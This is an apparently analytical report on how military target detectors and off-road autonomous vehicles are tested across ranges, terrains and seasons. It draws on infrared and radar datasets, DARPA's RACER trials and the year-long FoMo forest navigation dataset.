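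The explanation is incomplete, because the 4.5-kilometer images also show the familiar view and still had the worst scores. Targets in those images were only about 13 pixels wide and 5 high, so the detectors may have depended even more on having seen a vehicle in exactly that spot.

Safdar and colleagues made the split harder by testing beyond the longest training range. Their detector scored 99.6 on unused frames from the training ranges of 1 to 2.5 kilometers, but 37.7 at 3 kilometers. The score at 3 kilometers also varied widely by target, with 62.2 for the T-72 and 16.3 for the pickup truck. They cite a 2021 study by Cuellar and Mahalanobis that found a steeper drop. In that study, a general-purpose detector trained at 4 and 4.5 kilometers scored about 96 at those ranges but less than 4 at 5 kilometers.

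Viewing angle seems to matter less, at least at close range. Mital and colleagues trained a detector on vehicles seen from roughly the front or rear, and it scored 90.0 on side views. Adding computer-generated side views to the training set raised the score to 94.6. They used only night images from 1 to 2 kilometers, and the training and test images shared backgrounds, so the result does not show that a detector would handle a new angle as well in a new place.

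The database is less suited to splits by time or by target. Developers could train on night runs and test on day runs, but this would compare night and day in only one valley. Safdar and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chen and others in which a detector scored 99.5 at night and 85.5 by day at 5 kilometers, probably because vehicles stood out more from the cool ground at night. Developers could also leave one vehicle out of training and check whether the detector still finds it as a vehicle. They could not check whether a detector trained on one T-72 recognizes another, because the database has only one vehicle of each type.

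### Why 1,800 frames are not 1,800 observations

At 10 miles per hour, a vehicle on the circle turns about 5 degrees a second, or less than a fifth of a degree between frames. The sky, the ground and the engine temperature hardly change during the minute, so a detector that finds the vehicle in one frame will probably find it in the next.

Statisticians have a standard way to estimate how many independent observations a group of similar ones is worth. If a run has *m* frames, and *r* is the average correlation between the detector's results on two frames from that run, then

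effective observations per run = *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If the frames in a run of 1,800 are uncorrelated, they provide as much information as 1,800 independent observations. A correlation of 0.1 between frames reduces that to about ten observations, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to about two. These correlations are illustrative, and the real value depends on the detector and the run.

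If a detector finds the vehicle in 95 percent of a run's frames, the standard error would be about 0.5 percentage points for independent frames. With ten effective observations it is about 7 points, so the detector could easily be much better or worse than it looks. Filming for longer barely helps because, at a correlation of 0.1, even an endless run is equivalent to no more than ten independent observations. A second, independent run doubles the total.

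The runs in this database are also not fully independent, because they share a valley, two cameras and a set of vehicles. This matters less for studying the effects of viewing angle or range, since the database has dozens of angles for each vehicle and nine ranges. But it includes only one T-72 and one valley, so no number of frames can show how much a detector's score would vary from valley to valley.

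### Collections at Angers and from the air

A NATO research group, SET-140, made an open collection of infrared images for comparing image-processing methods. Research groups could not share most of their own images because they showed classified targets or came from classified cameras. SET-140 therefore ran a measurement campaign at a French government proving ground in Angers to produce images for open distribution. They were meant for testing methods that combine images from several cameras, sharpen detail, raise local contrast or correct uneven pixels. Judging a sharpening method requires the same scene before and after processing, so a repeatable scene matters more than a wide range of climates. Angers gives detector developers a second landscape, but it is still a single site. *SET-260*, by Borghgraef, Châteauneuf and colleagues, describes a later NATO group's measurements of how drones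 look to visible and infrared cameras.

The best-known radar collection, MSTAR, controlled the viewing angle especially closely. In 1995 and 1996, an aircraft recorded parked military vehicles from all sides with a synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from echoes gathered along the flight path. In the usual benchmark, developers train on images taken looking down at 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees, a small change. The collection includes more than one T-72, so they can also test on one that was not in the training set. The Air Force still lists MSTAR on the Sensor Data Management System's *Available Data* page. Radar works at night and in any weather, but radar classifiers can also learn to rely on something other than the target. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (Belloni, Balleri and colleagues, 2017) cites recognition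 methods that kept scoring well even when the targets were hidden, which suggests bias in the data.

### The case for controlled collections

Newer datasets are often more varied. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes infrared drone datasets that together cover cities and countryside, several flight heights and different kinds of weather. However, when a detector does badly on one of them, it can be hard to tell why.

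*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection* (2026) reports that drone detectors trained on grayscale thermal datasets scored below 0.095, on a scale from 0 to 1, on another thermal dataset, LRDDv3. The datasets display heat differently, in shades of gray or in artificial colors, which may have contributed to the low scores. But the camera positions and scenes also differed, so the researchers could not isolate the cause.

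In the Night Vision directorate's collection, the same vehicles drove circles of the same size in front of the same cameras at every range. Poster and colleagues used this consistency to study how much of the surrounding image a detector should consider. At 4.5 kilometers, a detector limited to a window 41 pixels wide scored 24.5, while one with a 965-pixel window scored 13.2. At 2.5 kilometers, where targets look larger, a 105-pixel window did best. That pattern would have been much harder to see in ordinary footage, which mixes vehicles and distances. Kwan and colleagues compared the collection's visible-light and infrared cameras and found that visible light worked better by day and infrared at night.

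A shared collection also lets a buyer compare competing products fairly. If each company chose its own test images, a high score might only mean that the company had picked easy ones. In November 2000, a senior Pentagon official asked a working group to write guidelines for standard "problem sets", fully documented data that agencies could use to test any recognition algorithm. *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments* argues that these sets would make assessments consistent and let sponsors measure progress.

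These are good reasons to keep using controlled sets, but the control is rarely complete. In the directorate's database, a change of range often brought a change of background as well, which was noticeable only on a careful look at the images. The ranking of detectors may also differ on other data. YOLOv5x, the largest model in its family, did worse than the small YOLOv5s at every unseen range in the valley. But when Poster and colleagues used a varied set of about 28,000 drone and satellite images, the large model scored 64.0 and the small one 54.9. An army that chose between them using only the valley images could have picked the wrong one for varied terrain.

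### Restricted and newer collections

Much larger military collections exist, but outsiders know them mainly from catalog descriptions. The Eglin Signature Data Center, at an Air Force base in Florida, holds infrared, visible and radar data on US and foreign vehicles, along with some aircraft, boats and people. According to *Infrared Imagery Datasets* (Knight, 2020), teams record vehicles with cold engines, with engines running and after driving. They film from several heights and directions, against various backgrounds, in various environmental conditions and through the daily cycle of heating and cooling. Calibrated images usually come with weather records and ground truth.

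Much of the data is classified, and a contractor needs a government sponsor to request any of it. Knight does not list the number of sites, seasons or climates, so readers cannot tell from the public description how well the center covers snow or forest. Most of the images come from commercial test cameras rather than the sensors on military vehicles, so deploying a detector may introduce a further distribution shift.

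The Air Force Research Laboratory has its own archive. *A look into AFRL/SNA's sensor data archive and collection methodologies* (2005) distinguishes highly controlled collections from ones that resemble operational exercises. Even with these archives, suitable data is scarce. DSIAC has publicly appealed for aerial infrared images, preferably with labels and weather data, for Defense Department researchers.

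European companies and institutes have recently made a restricted collection that includes winter footage. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, used 3,316 frames from 80 videos in it. A drone filmed 13 of the videos at a military site in Fontevraud, France, in mild weather with some rain. Cameras on the ground filmed the other 67 near Kongsberg, Norway, in snow. The vehicles included T-72 tanks and several armored carriers, sometimes partly hidden by trees or rain.

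Because only the project's partners can see the images, Liezenga and colleagues could be sure that no public detector had been trained on them. They tested eight families of detectors trained on civilian images, and the best reached an average precision of nearly 30 out of 100 in both the aerial and ground views. Further training on civilian drone images from Chinese cities improved results on the aerial views but worsened them on the ground views. They concluded that developers still need military images for training.

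This collection has 3,316 frames from 80 videos, or only about 41 per video, so its frame count overstates its variety much less than the older database's does. But its two sites differ in viewpoint as well as weather. If a detector does worse in Norway, the cause may be the snow, the low camera angle, or the place itself. Drone footage of some of the same vehicles in the Norwegian snow would have let the researchers separate the effect of viewpoint from the effects of the site and its weather.

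## Off-road autonomous vehicle trials, from PerceptOR to RACER

Off-road driving trials expose some perception errors directly, because a driverless vehicle that misjudges the ground may hit a rock, get stuck or stop for no reason. When a detector misses a truck, by contrast, the error can go unnoticed. Driving trials also carry the sensors across miles of varied ground, whereas a target collection may record a single valley. The best-known recent American series was RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency). DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, ran it from 2021 to early 2026.

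### Mapping where a vehicle can drive

Frey, Patel and colleagues (2024) point out in *RoadRunner* that software on a paved road can mostly find its way by recognizing lanes, signs and other vehicles. Natural ground has no markings or traffic rules, so off-road software has to judge whether the vehicle can cross each patch. Shape alone is a poor guide, because a clump of tall grass that a vehicle can drive through can look much like a boulder of the same height in a laser scan.

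The usual result is a grid map, seen from above and centered on the vehicle. RoadRunner, a learned model from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and ETH Zurich, produces a grid 100 meters on a side, with cells 20 centimeters across. For each cell it estimates the height of the ground and a risk from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) also estimates a maximum speed for each cell. A planning program then compares possible paths across the grid and picks one that makes good progress at an acceptable risk.

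The safe speed also depends on how far ahead the map is reliable, because the vehicle has to be able to stop before it reaches a hazard:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

X-Racer, JPL's older mapping program, took about half a second to turn a sensor reading into a finished map. If a vehicle on loose ground brakes at 4 meters per second squared, it needs about 21 meters to stop from 25 miles per hour and 74 meters from 50, including the distance it travels during that delay. The second distance is beyond the 50 meters that RoadRunner's grid extends ahead. A successor, *RoadRunner M&M* (2024), maps several ranges to cover more ground ahead. If mud or wet grass halves the braking rate, stopping from 25 miles per hour takes 37 meters, so a vehicle whose map shows every obstacle correctly could still drive too fast to stop in time.

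### How RoadRunner learned its maps

Frey and colleagues used later measurements to label earlier ones, because nobody could label 250,000 cells by hand per training example. X-Racer combines hand-written rules with software that classifies terrain in camera images. Its map is good near the vehicle, where the laser scanners return many points, and poor farther away. When the vehicle is 40 meters from a tree, X-Racer may have almost no laser points on it. A few seconds later, beside the tree, X-Racer can map the trunk and the passable ground under the branches.

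The researchers therefore combined all the X-Racer maps from a 60-second window into one. For each cell, they kept the latest risk estimate that passed a confidence threshold and the lowest height estimate. They had also tried keeping the highest risk, but the maps then overstated the risk, because X-Racer often marks ground as impassable until it has enough measurements. They then trained RoadRunner to predict the combined map from the previous height map and what the vehicle's four cameras and three laser scanners had recorded at the earlier moment.

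The data came from eight drives near Paso Robles, California, totaling 16.5 kilometers. The training data covered less than an hour of driving. Frey and colleagues tested the model on the last part of the training drives and on drives in a different area with similar hills and vegetation. In the table, recall is the share of hazardous cells that the software found, and precision is the share of cells it marked as hazardous that really were.

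| Data | X-Racer recall | RoadRunner recall | X-Racer precision | RoadRunner precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training drives | 29% | 90% | 34% | 78% |
| Last part of the same drives | 31% | 36% | 40% | 51% |
| Different place nearby | 32% | 30% | 22% | 41% |

The recall of 30 percent covers the whole grid, including ground hidden behind hills. X-Racer's map was nearly perfect close to the vehicle, so the low score doesn't mean that the vehicle would hit most hazards. RoadRunner's recall fell from 90 to 36 percent on the last part of the same drives, while X-Racer's rules had no such drop. Much of what RoadRunner learned therefore applied only to the exact ground in its training data.

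RoadRunner still improved on X-Racer. On the drives in a different location, its average squared error in risk was 48 percent lower. The paper gives the improvement as 52.3 percent, but that is the share of the error that remained. RoadRunner also cut the delay to about 140 milliseconds.

RoadRunner's ground truth is limited because it comes from X-Racer rather than an independent survey. X-Racer misses wire fences, so the training maps label them as safe. On one drive, a car following the test vehicle left false obstacles in the combined map. Frey and colleagues state that they showed the model working in only one ecological region and don't expect it to adapt smoothly to entirely new ones.

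### Earlier tests on unfamiliar ground

Long before RACER, DARPA tried to prevent developers from fitting their software to a known course. In PerceptOR, in the early 2000s, teams put cameras and laser scanners on off-road vehicles and ran them at sites where they had not rehearsed. Most of the software used hand-written rules and, according to Frey and colleagues, failed to generalize to complex terrain. The next program, LAGR (Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles), used machine learning, and DARPA's own staff ran each team's software on identical robots over courses the developers had not seen. One LAGR method used reliable measurements of nearby ground to train an image classifier for ground farther away, much as RoadRunner uses later measurements. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) recounts that vehicles in the 2004 Grand Challenge had to cross 240 kilometers of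 desert between Los Angeles and Las Vegas. None finished, but five vehicles completed a different desert course the next year. DARPA released the route only about two hours before the start, but it then gave teams a detailed list of satellite-navigation points to follow, so the vehicles did not have to find their own way across open country.

### RACER's field experiments

RACER's minimum goal was software that could drive off road as fast as a person, according to DARPA's program page, *RACER*. In October 2021, DARPA chose teams from Carnegie Mellon University, JPL and the University of Washington. It gave them identical two-ton all-terrain vehicles with the same sensors and computers, so differences between their results would come mainly from the software. *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (DARPA, 2022) reports that the agency also shared more than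 100 terabytes of sensor data from over 500 kilometers of terrain on the West Coast and in the Mid-Atlantic. The vehicles record four terabytes an hour, so this was roughly 25 hours of driving.

DARPA then held eight experiments. Its accounts include no intervention counts for any of them, so the table omits that column. Light vehicles are the two-ton model, and heavy vehicles are 12-ton tracked vehicles about the size of a planned robotic combat vehicle.

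| No. | Date | Site | Terrain | Vehicles | Distance | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March–April 2022 | Fort Irwin, California | Desert with rocks, bushes and ditches | Light | 40+ runs of about 2 miles | Just under 20 mph |
| 2 | September 2022 | Camp Roberts, California | Steep hills, slippery surfaces, ditches | Light | Not stated | Not stated |
| 3 | March 2023 | Fort Irwin | Desert with rocks, bushes, ditches and trees | 12 light | 246 miles in 55+ runs | About 25 mph |
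| 4 | Autumn 2023 | Military training areas in Texas | Dense plants, trees, slopes, creek crossings | Light; first heavy | 150+ miles in 30+ runs (light); 30+ miles (heavy) | 30 mph (light) |
| 5 | By July 2024 | Fort Hood, Texas | Not stated | Light | Program record, no figure | Program record, no figure |
| 6–7 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| 8 | Autumn 2025 | Fort Irwin | Desert | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

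In the first experiment, the teams struggled most to recognize and avoid obstacles at higher speeds. According to DARPA's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022), the hills at Camp Roberts were meant to add control and long-range planning problems.

The third experiment was the first with nobody on board, although a safety operator followed in another vehicle. DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) reports speeds of about 25 miles per hour, but the vehicles covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 miles per hour. The average is the better measure of cross-country progress, because a vehicle can reach its top speed on one easy stretch. DARPA required teams in the next phase to double their speeds, but it has not published an average for any later experiment.

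The Texas trial in 2023 was the strictest test of distribution shift. The two teams still in the program, from JPL and the University of Washington, had never driven in the training areas or seen sensor data from them, and they got no practice before the scored runs. They could improve their software only on site during the experiment. According to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), the vehicles drove unoccupied over a 15-square-mile area and did equally well at night. The heavy vehicle had the easier task of following a set route while engineers checked its controls and collected data.

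Only JPL's team has publicly reported a result for the fifth experiment. It announced speed and distance records for the project at Fort Hood, then called Fort Cavazos (JPL, 2024). For the eighth experiment, *RACER* (Catala, 2026) includes a photograph of the heavy vehicle at Fort Irwin on October 29, 2025, but does not identify the event.

The top speed rose from almost 20 to 30 miles per hour between the first and fourth experiments, and the runs got longer. The courses also changed, so easier ground could explain some of the gain, although the Texas terrain had more vegetation to drive through. Repeating an old course with the newest software in similar weather would have separated the effect of the software from that of the terrain. Fort Irwin would have been the obvious place, since DARPA went back there twice.

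### What a count of interventions measures

An intervention is when a person takes over from, stops or rescues the vehicle. Distance driven per intervention is a simple score, but testers also need the average speed, because a vehicle can usually avoid some interventions by driving more slowly. DARPA's goals for the second phase combined higher average speeds with fewer interventions.

Driving a short distance without interventions is weak evidence that a vehicle is reliable. Suppose a vehicle drove 150 miles, about the total for the Texas trial, with no interventions. If interventions occur at random, a system that averages one every 50 miles would still do this about 5 percent of the time. Testers could therefore be fairly confident that the true rate was lower than one per 50 miles, but only for similar terrain and weather.

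The count also depends on the operator. A cautious operator may stop the vehicle for a bush that the vehicle would have driven around. An operator in a chase vehicle may notice danger later than one on board, so moving the operator would have made counts from the first and third RACER experiments hard to compare.

Many operator interventions have nothing to do with perception. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) reports trials of a full-size off-road vehicle, each recorded as a success or a takeover. Any steering correction by the operator ended the trial, so successful trials included none. The vehicle had no cameras or laser scanners. It used precise satellite and inertial positioning and a terrain model made in advance, so the results measured how well the software controlled the vehicle.

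Perception errors can also occur without an intervention. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) describes a field comparison in which a method that used only the shape of the ground wove back and forth in tall grass. It still reached the goal, so a tester counting interventions would have given it a perfect score. The Army's method of checking a vehicle's map against a digital model of the course would reveal such errors.

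### Soldiers use the vehicles

RACER ended with soldiers using its vehicles in training. In October 2025, engineers at Fort Hood used the heavy vehicle to tow a line charge, a string of explosives that a rocket pulls across a minefield to clear a path. Roaten reports in *DARPA unmanned vehicle undergoes first integration with US Army MICLIC* that the vehicle had never towed a trailer before, and that its control settings had to change to keep the trailer from flipping. Soldiers learned the basics of the interface in about an hour.

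In November, the regiment that plays the enemy at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin sent light vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a live exercise. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) suggests that a robot could replace scouts who now go 12 to 15 kilometers into enemy territory.

DARPA describes the vehicles in that autumn's events as able to cross complex terrain without human intervention. Army accounts describe more limited autonomy. *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise* (Davis, 2025) calls the breaching vehicle semi-autonomous. In *Innovating warfighting* (Connery, 2026), a Fort Hood soldier describes usually just giving the vehicle a destination, but taking over with a controller when the ground gets too narrow or difficult.

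Both descriptions could be accurate for different runs. Taking over is sensible during a breach, when a stuck vehicle could block the only path through a minefield. But it removes the most informative part of a perception test, since nobody learns whether the software would have found its way through the narrow gap. The events are good evidence that soldiers can learn to use the vehicles quickly, but much weaker evidence about perception, because the public accounts give no distances or error counts.

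### Climates and seasons

Every RACER experiment with a known site took place in California or Texas, between about 31° and 36° north. Fort Irwin is in the Mojave Desert. The teams were at Camp Roberts, in central California, in September, near the end of the dry summer. Texas was greener, and DARPA's photographs from there include wet, dense vegetation around a creek bed. Under the Army's 2008 draft classification, these sites cover parts of the dry and humid temperate environments, but none of the polar or humid tropical ones.

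None of the dated experiments took place in midwinter, and the published descriptions mention no snow, jungle or deep mud. DARPA's closing account does not describe the sixth and seventh experiments, so they could have included one of these conditions. However, the agency would probably have publicized a successful drive through snow or jungle.

The teams also practiced on their own. *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022), an account by Carnegie Mellon's robotics engineering center, NREC, says the university's team drove in rugged parts of western Pennsylvania. Teams received their vehicles in November 2021 and went to the Mojave the following March, so Carnegie Mellon's team may well have met snow or mud that winter. Such practice could improve the software, but without a published score, a buyer can't use it to judge how the vehicle performs in those conditions.

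Each missing condition would cause a different problem for a system like RoadRunner. Snow can fill a ditch, so that the cameras and laser scanners record a smooth surface instead of the drop beneath. X-Racer removes dust from its scans partly by using the strength of the laser reflections, and developers would have to check whether this also works for falling snow.

In jungle, leaves close to the vehicle block its laser beams. X-Racer can ignore branches more than 2.5 meters above the ground, which lets the vehicle drive under an oak but does not help with thick undergrowth. Mud is difficult even when the sensors work perfectly, because an accurate map of its surface does not show how deep or soft it is.

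### Retraining in a day

DARPA's program manager, Stuart Young, said that retraining a model for a new environment, which would normally take weeks, can now take a day. If this holds for very different terrain, an army would have much less need to test and train for every environment in advance. DARPA's closing account gives no measurement to support the statement. It does not name the old and new terrain, give the amount of data or the vehicle's performance before and after retraining, or make clear whether the day includes collecting the data.

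Inside GNSS's *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* states that DARPA used the last experiment to validate the rapid retraining process, but DARPA says only that the experiment proved the perception architecture. The experiment took place at Fort Irwin, where the program had already tested twice, so the site was not an obvious choice for showing adaptation to unfamiliar terrain.

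The computing for retraining could still plausibly be done in a day. RoadRunner trained on less than an hour of driving, using one consumer graphics card and no human labeling of those drives. Labeling images by hand could easily have taken up much of the weeks that retraining used to require.

However, someone first has to drive a vehicle with the right sensors through the new terrain. Soldiers could do this on their own side of a front line, but perhaps not in the area where they want to send the robot. The data will also cover only the conditions during the drive. A team that arrives in a German forest in October can retrain for fallen leaves by the next evening, but it has to wait until winter to collect data on snow.

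The automatic labels can fail in new terrain too. JPL trained X-Racer's image classifier partly on images that people had labeled by hand. If the classifier mistakes thin ice for firm ground, RoadRunner will learn the same mistake. Triest and colleagues partly avoid this by learning from the routes that expert drivers choose, though this works only where the drivers know the ground. A local driver who steers around a snow-filled ditch shows the model to avoid that spot, even if the sensors cannot detect the ditch.

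Testing could then become the slowest step. Retraining on snow may change how the model handles sand, so testers would want to repeat at least some runs on the old terrain. To check Young's statement, they could score the vehicle on new terrain, retrain it for a day, and score it again on different ground nearby and on an earlier course. The Texas trial came close to this design because the teams could adapt their software on site, but DARPA did not publish separate results for the first and last runs.

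### Fort Knox and Germany in 2026

DARPA kept using the vehicles after RACER ended. On October 15, 2026, four of them searched for targets at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in a demonstration that US European Command had requested. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that one vehicle used satellite imagery to climb a hill and stopped halfway up when it spotted a possible target. Two others moved forward to support it before a simulated rocket strike on a target about 300 yards away. A human operator could review the vehicles' findings and decide whether to launch an explosive drone.

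This was a harder perception task than most in RACER, because the vehicles had to look for targets as well as drivable ground. Campbell and Slayton give no counts of targets, misses or false alarms, so the single success could have come from a reliable detector or an easy target.

DARPA chose Fort Knox partly because its terrain could stand in for Europe. Kentucky has leafy woods and hills, as much of central Europe does, but the match is only partial. In mid-October the noon sun is about 12° higher at Fort Knox than in Bavaria, so shadows are shorter. The villages and farm buildings also look different. Testing on one day in October also misses the bare woods and wet snow of a European winter.

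The Army had tested in Europe itself that spring. At a competition in Vilseck, Bavaria, that ended on March 13, three companies showed autonomous versions of Polaris off-road vehicles, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army tests Polaris autonomous ground vehicles in Germany*. One was Overland AI, which grew out of the University of Washington's work on RACER. Together, the two events covered woods in autumn and at the end of winter, but the companies and tasks differed, so their results cannot be compared directly. The Defense Department also planned a ground-robot demonstration at Camp Grafton, North Dakota, in mid-October, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*. Winters there are cold and snowy, but October is too early to count on snow.

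### Smaller field studies

Trials outside DARPA's experiments usually cover much shorter distances, but researchers publish more about individual failures. The 2025 study of implicit terrain representation compared three methods on several short courses. WayFASTER, a learned method, classified a log as passable on one course and steered the vehicle into leaf-covered rocks on another. With the method based on shape alone, the vehicle got stuck on both courses because the method classified grass and bushes as solid or planned too cautiously to find a way out. The study's own method got the vehicle past the log in two of three trials. In the third, a wheel hit the trunk and the vehicle lost track of its position.

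Three trials are too few for a reliable success rate, but the descriptions are useful because they identify each method's errors, which DARPA's totals of miles and hours do not.

Field AI, another company that grew out of the program, worked with Carnegie Mellon on TravSUITE. Triest and colleagues report that in trials with a real vehicle, predicting hidden parts of the map and allowing for uncertainty reduced navigation errors by 80 percent and raised speeds by 5 percent, so the gain in safety did not come from slowing down.

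Cost is one reason there are so few trials. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a full-size research vehicle with sensors at around $150,000, and a crash can be dangerous as well as expensive. The paper's alternative is a one-fifth-scale truck that costs about $9,000, weighs 11 to 13 kilograms and drives at up to 10 meters per second (about 22 miles per hour). Researchers can afford to crash it, so they can look for the conditions in which it fails. The results do not transfer fully to a combat vehicle, because knee-high grass can block the small truck's low camera, and rocks that a large vehicle would roll over can stop the truck.

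Simulation is another way to save money. In *Performance Characterization of a Point-Cloud-Based Path Planner in Off-Road Terrain* (Majhor and Bos, 2025), a small wheeled robot completed more than 98 percent of 30,000 simulated drives and all 30 real ones. Settings that did better in simulation also did better in the field, and Majhor and Bos suggest that limited field tests could replace long campaigns.

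That is reasonable for adjusting the path planner they studied. But the 30 successes alone do not establish a 98 percent success rate, because a robot that failed one drive in ten would still have about a 4 percent chance of completing all 30. The researchers also mapped the site beforehand by driving the robot around it under remote control, and they used satellite positioning accurate to centimeters. The robot therefore never had to judge unfamiliar ground while driving, which is when leaf-covered rocks and snow-filled ditches cause trouble.

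## Driving the same route through a whole year

DARPA's off-road trials kept moving to new sites while the software improved, so their results mix the effects of place, season and software. Another approach is to drive the same vehicle and sensors along the same route many times in a year. The hills, roads and buildings stay nearly the same, so most differences between recordings come from the season, the weather and the light.

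### Separating season from site

Suppose an army tests a vehicle detector once in each of three climates (the scores are invented). The detector finds 90 percent of vehicles at Yuma in July, 60 percent at Fort Greely in January and 70 percent in Panama in October. As a rough model,

score = effect of the site + effect of the season + effect of that day's weather

Three scores are too few to separate these effects. The 30-point gap between Yuma and Fort Greely could come from the spruce forest, the snow or ice fog that happened to form on the test day.

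A second visit to Fort Greely, in July, would help separate the effects of site and season. If the detector then finds 85 percent, 25 of the 30 points come from whatever changed at Fort Greely between July and January, because both scores are from the same site. The other 5 points are the difference between the two sites in July. This split is crude because January brings deep snow to Fort Greely but mild sunshine to Yuma, so the 25 points apply only to Fort Greely.

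Testers also need several visits in each season. If daily scores within a season have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between one January day and one July day has a standard error of about 14 points. Testing on four days in each season would halve that to about 7.

### A year in Forêt Montmorency

Researchers from Université Laval and the University of Toronto repeated a set of routes in Forêt Montmorency, a boreal forest 80 km north of Quebec City that gets about 6 meters of snow a year. *FoMo* (Boxan, Jeanson and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset. The main collection ran from November 2024 to October 2025, with snow on the ground for five months. The twelfth and last deployment followed on the night of November 3.

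Daily average temperatures ranged from −19 °C on January 29 to 18 °C on July 30, although the list of deployments has none on July 30. The vehicle was a half-tonne Clearpath Warthog robot. It carried a forward-facing stereo camera, a rear-facing camera, two lidars (laser scanners), a rotating radar, and sensors for wheel speed, acceleration and turning. Three satellite receivers on the robot and a fixed receiver nearby supplied the ground truth, which was accurate to centimeters in the open and to tens of centimeters under trees. A weather station on the site took a reading every minute.

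| Route | Length | Ground | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 300 m | Paved loop near buildings | 12 |
| Blue | 550 m | Road and forest track | 10 |
| Green | 700 m | Steep, off trail, dense vegetation | 10 |
| Magenta | 700 m | Rocky quarry, off trail, with a creek | 10 |
| Yellow | 1,900 m | Mostly forest roads | 9 |
| Orange | 2,200 m | Forest roads and a quarry | 9 |

The 60 runs total about 64 km. The team replaced the robot's wheels with tracks for the January and March deployments, the only ones in deep winter, so a change in vibration or wheel slip could come from the snow or from the tracks. In the two snowiest deployments, the robot also took a different path on the Green route because the usual slope was too steep to climb.

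The dataset has its largest gaps in spring, during the thaw. In April the robot was back on wheels, and melting snow kept it off every route except Red and Blue. In May a battery problem ended the work after three routes.

### Results by month

Boxan and colleagues tested how well four methods could track the robot's position on the Yellow route. The simplest method, dead reckoning, counts wheel turns and uses motion sensors to estimate direction. The others use lidar, radar or the stereo camera, and each started with a map it built from the January 29 run. The table gives drift, the position error as a percentage of the distance traveled. With a drift of 5 percent, the estimated position is off by 5 meters after the robot travels 100 meters.

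| Run | Dead reckoning | Lidar | Radar | Stereo camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 21 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 1.2 (partial) |
| November 28 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 14.2 | 1.5 |
| January 29 | 15.3 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 2.4 |
| March 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 32.3 | 7.6 |
| June 26 | 3.9 | 11.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| August 20 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 1.3 (partial) |
| September 24 | 5.0 | 25.4 (partial) | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| October 14 | 3.7 | 46.5 | 24.6 | 0.9 |
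| November 3, night | 4.6 | 4.3 | 9.3 | Too short to score |

Dead reckoning did badly only in January, when the robot got stuck in fresh snow with its tracks spinning. The camera method failed on the rainy night in November.

The lidar results don't consistently follow the seasons. The ground was free of snow in both August and October, yet drift was 4.0 percent in August and 46.5 percent in October. In October the method went wrong at a sharp turn where two forest roads meet, and the error spoiled the rest of the run. The January map showed high snowbanks at that turn, which were gone in October. With only nine runs, a single event like this can look like a seasonal effect.

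The two November 2024 deployments make a cleaner comparison. They took place a week apart, both on wheels and with the sun at nearly the same height, but about 40 cm of snow fell in between. The lidar method's drift stayed at 5 percent or less in every test that involved the snowy run, so fresh snow alone caused it little trouble. The researchers attribute the larger winter errors to snowbanks, which came largely from plowing and were over 3 meters high in places.

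### Nine navigation methods in the same forest

Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026), in *One year in a forest*, used the same 60 runs to test nine methods. They processed the recordings afterward, so slow computers could not cause errors. They counted a run as a failure if the method stopped before 95 percent of the run was over, regardless of its error.

Dead reckoning drifted by 3.6 percent on average. It doesn't use data about the surroundings, so the researchers expected the other methods to drift less, but those methods drifted 10 percentage points more on average. Only the lidar methods were consistently better than dead reckoning. The best of them, KISS-ICP, was the only one with an average drift below 1 percent.

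Most of the problems came from the camera and radar methods. The best camera method, cuVSLAM, drifted by 8.7 percent. DROID-SLAM, which uses a neural network, drifted by more than 13 percent and failed in about 5 percent of runs, with all the failures coming from a night deployment. Radar Teach and Repeat failed in 17 percent of runs, mostly at one creek crossing. The crossing could cause failures in any month because the robot tipped downhill there, so the radar beam hit the ground on one side and pointed at the sky on the other.

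Some methods also try to correct their drift by recognizing places they have passed before. This reduced drift for the camera method ORB-SLAM3 on every route, by between 0.5 and 45.5 points. One radar method reported 9,860 matches over 48 runs, but most were false, and its drift rose by as much as 83 points on one route. Boreal forest roads look much alike, and place recognition was poor in every season, so researchers who tested only in winter might have wrongly attributed the failures to snow.

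To compare the seasons, the researchers took 20 km of data from the Yellow and Orange routes, split equally between summer, autumn and winter, and measured the error in distance traveled over every 10 meters. They left out spring for lack of data. The median error of the lidar method WILN stayed below 0.6 percent in all three seasons, while that of dead reckoning rose from under 0.9 percent in summer to 1.8 percent in autumn and winter. The radar methods' errors changed little. cuVSLAM and DROID-SLAM got significantly worse after summer, but ORB-SLAM3 did about as well in autumn as in summer.

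The researchers also found that the cameras struggled because smooth snow has almost none of the small, distinctive patches that camera methods follow from one image to the next. Patches on nearby ground, in the lower half of the image, are the most useful for measuring forward motion. The table shows where each method found its patches or, for DROID-SLAM, where the network assigned confidence. The last two columns give the range of median errors, from the images with the best views of the ground to those with the worst.

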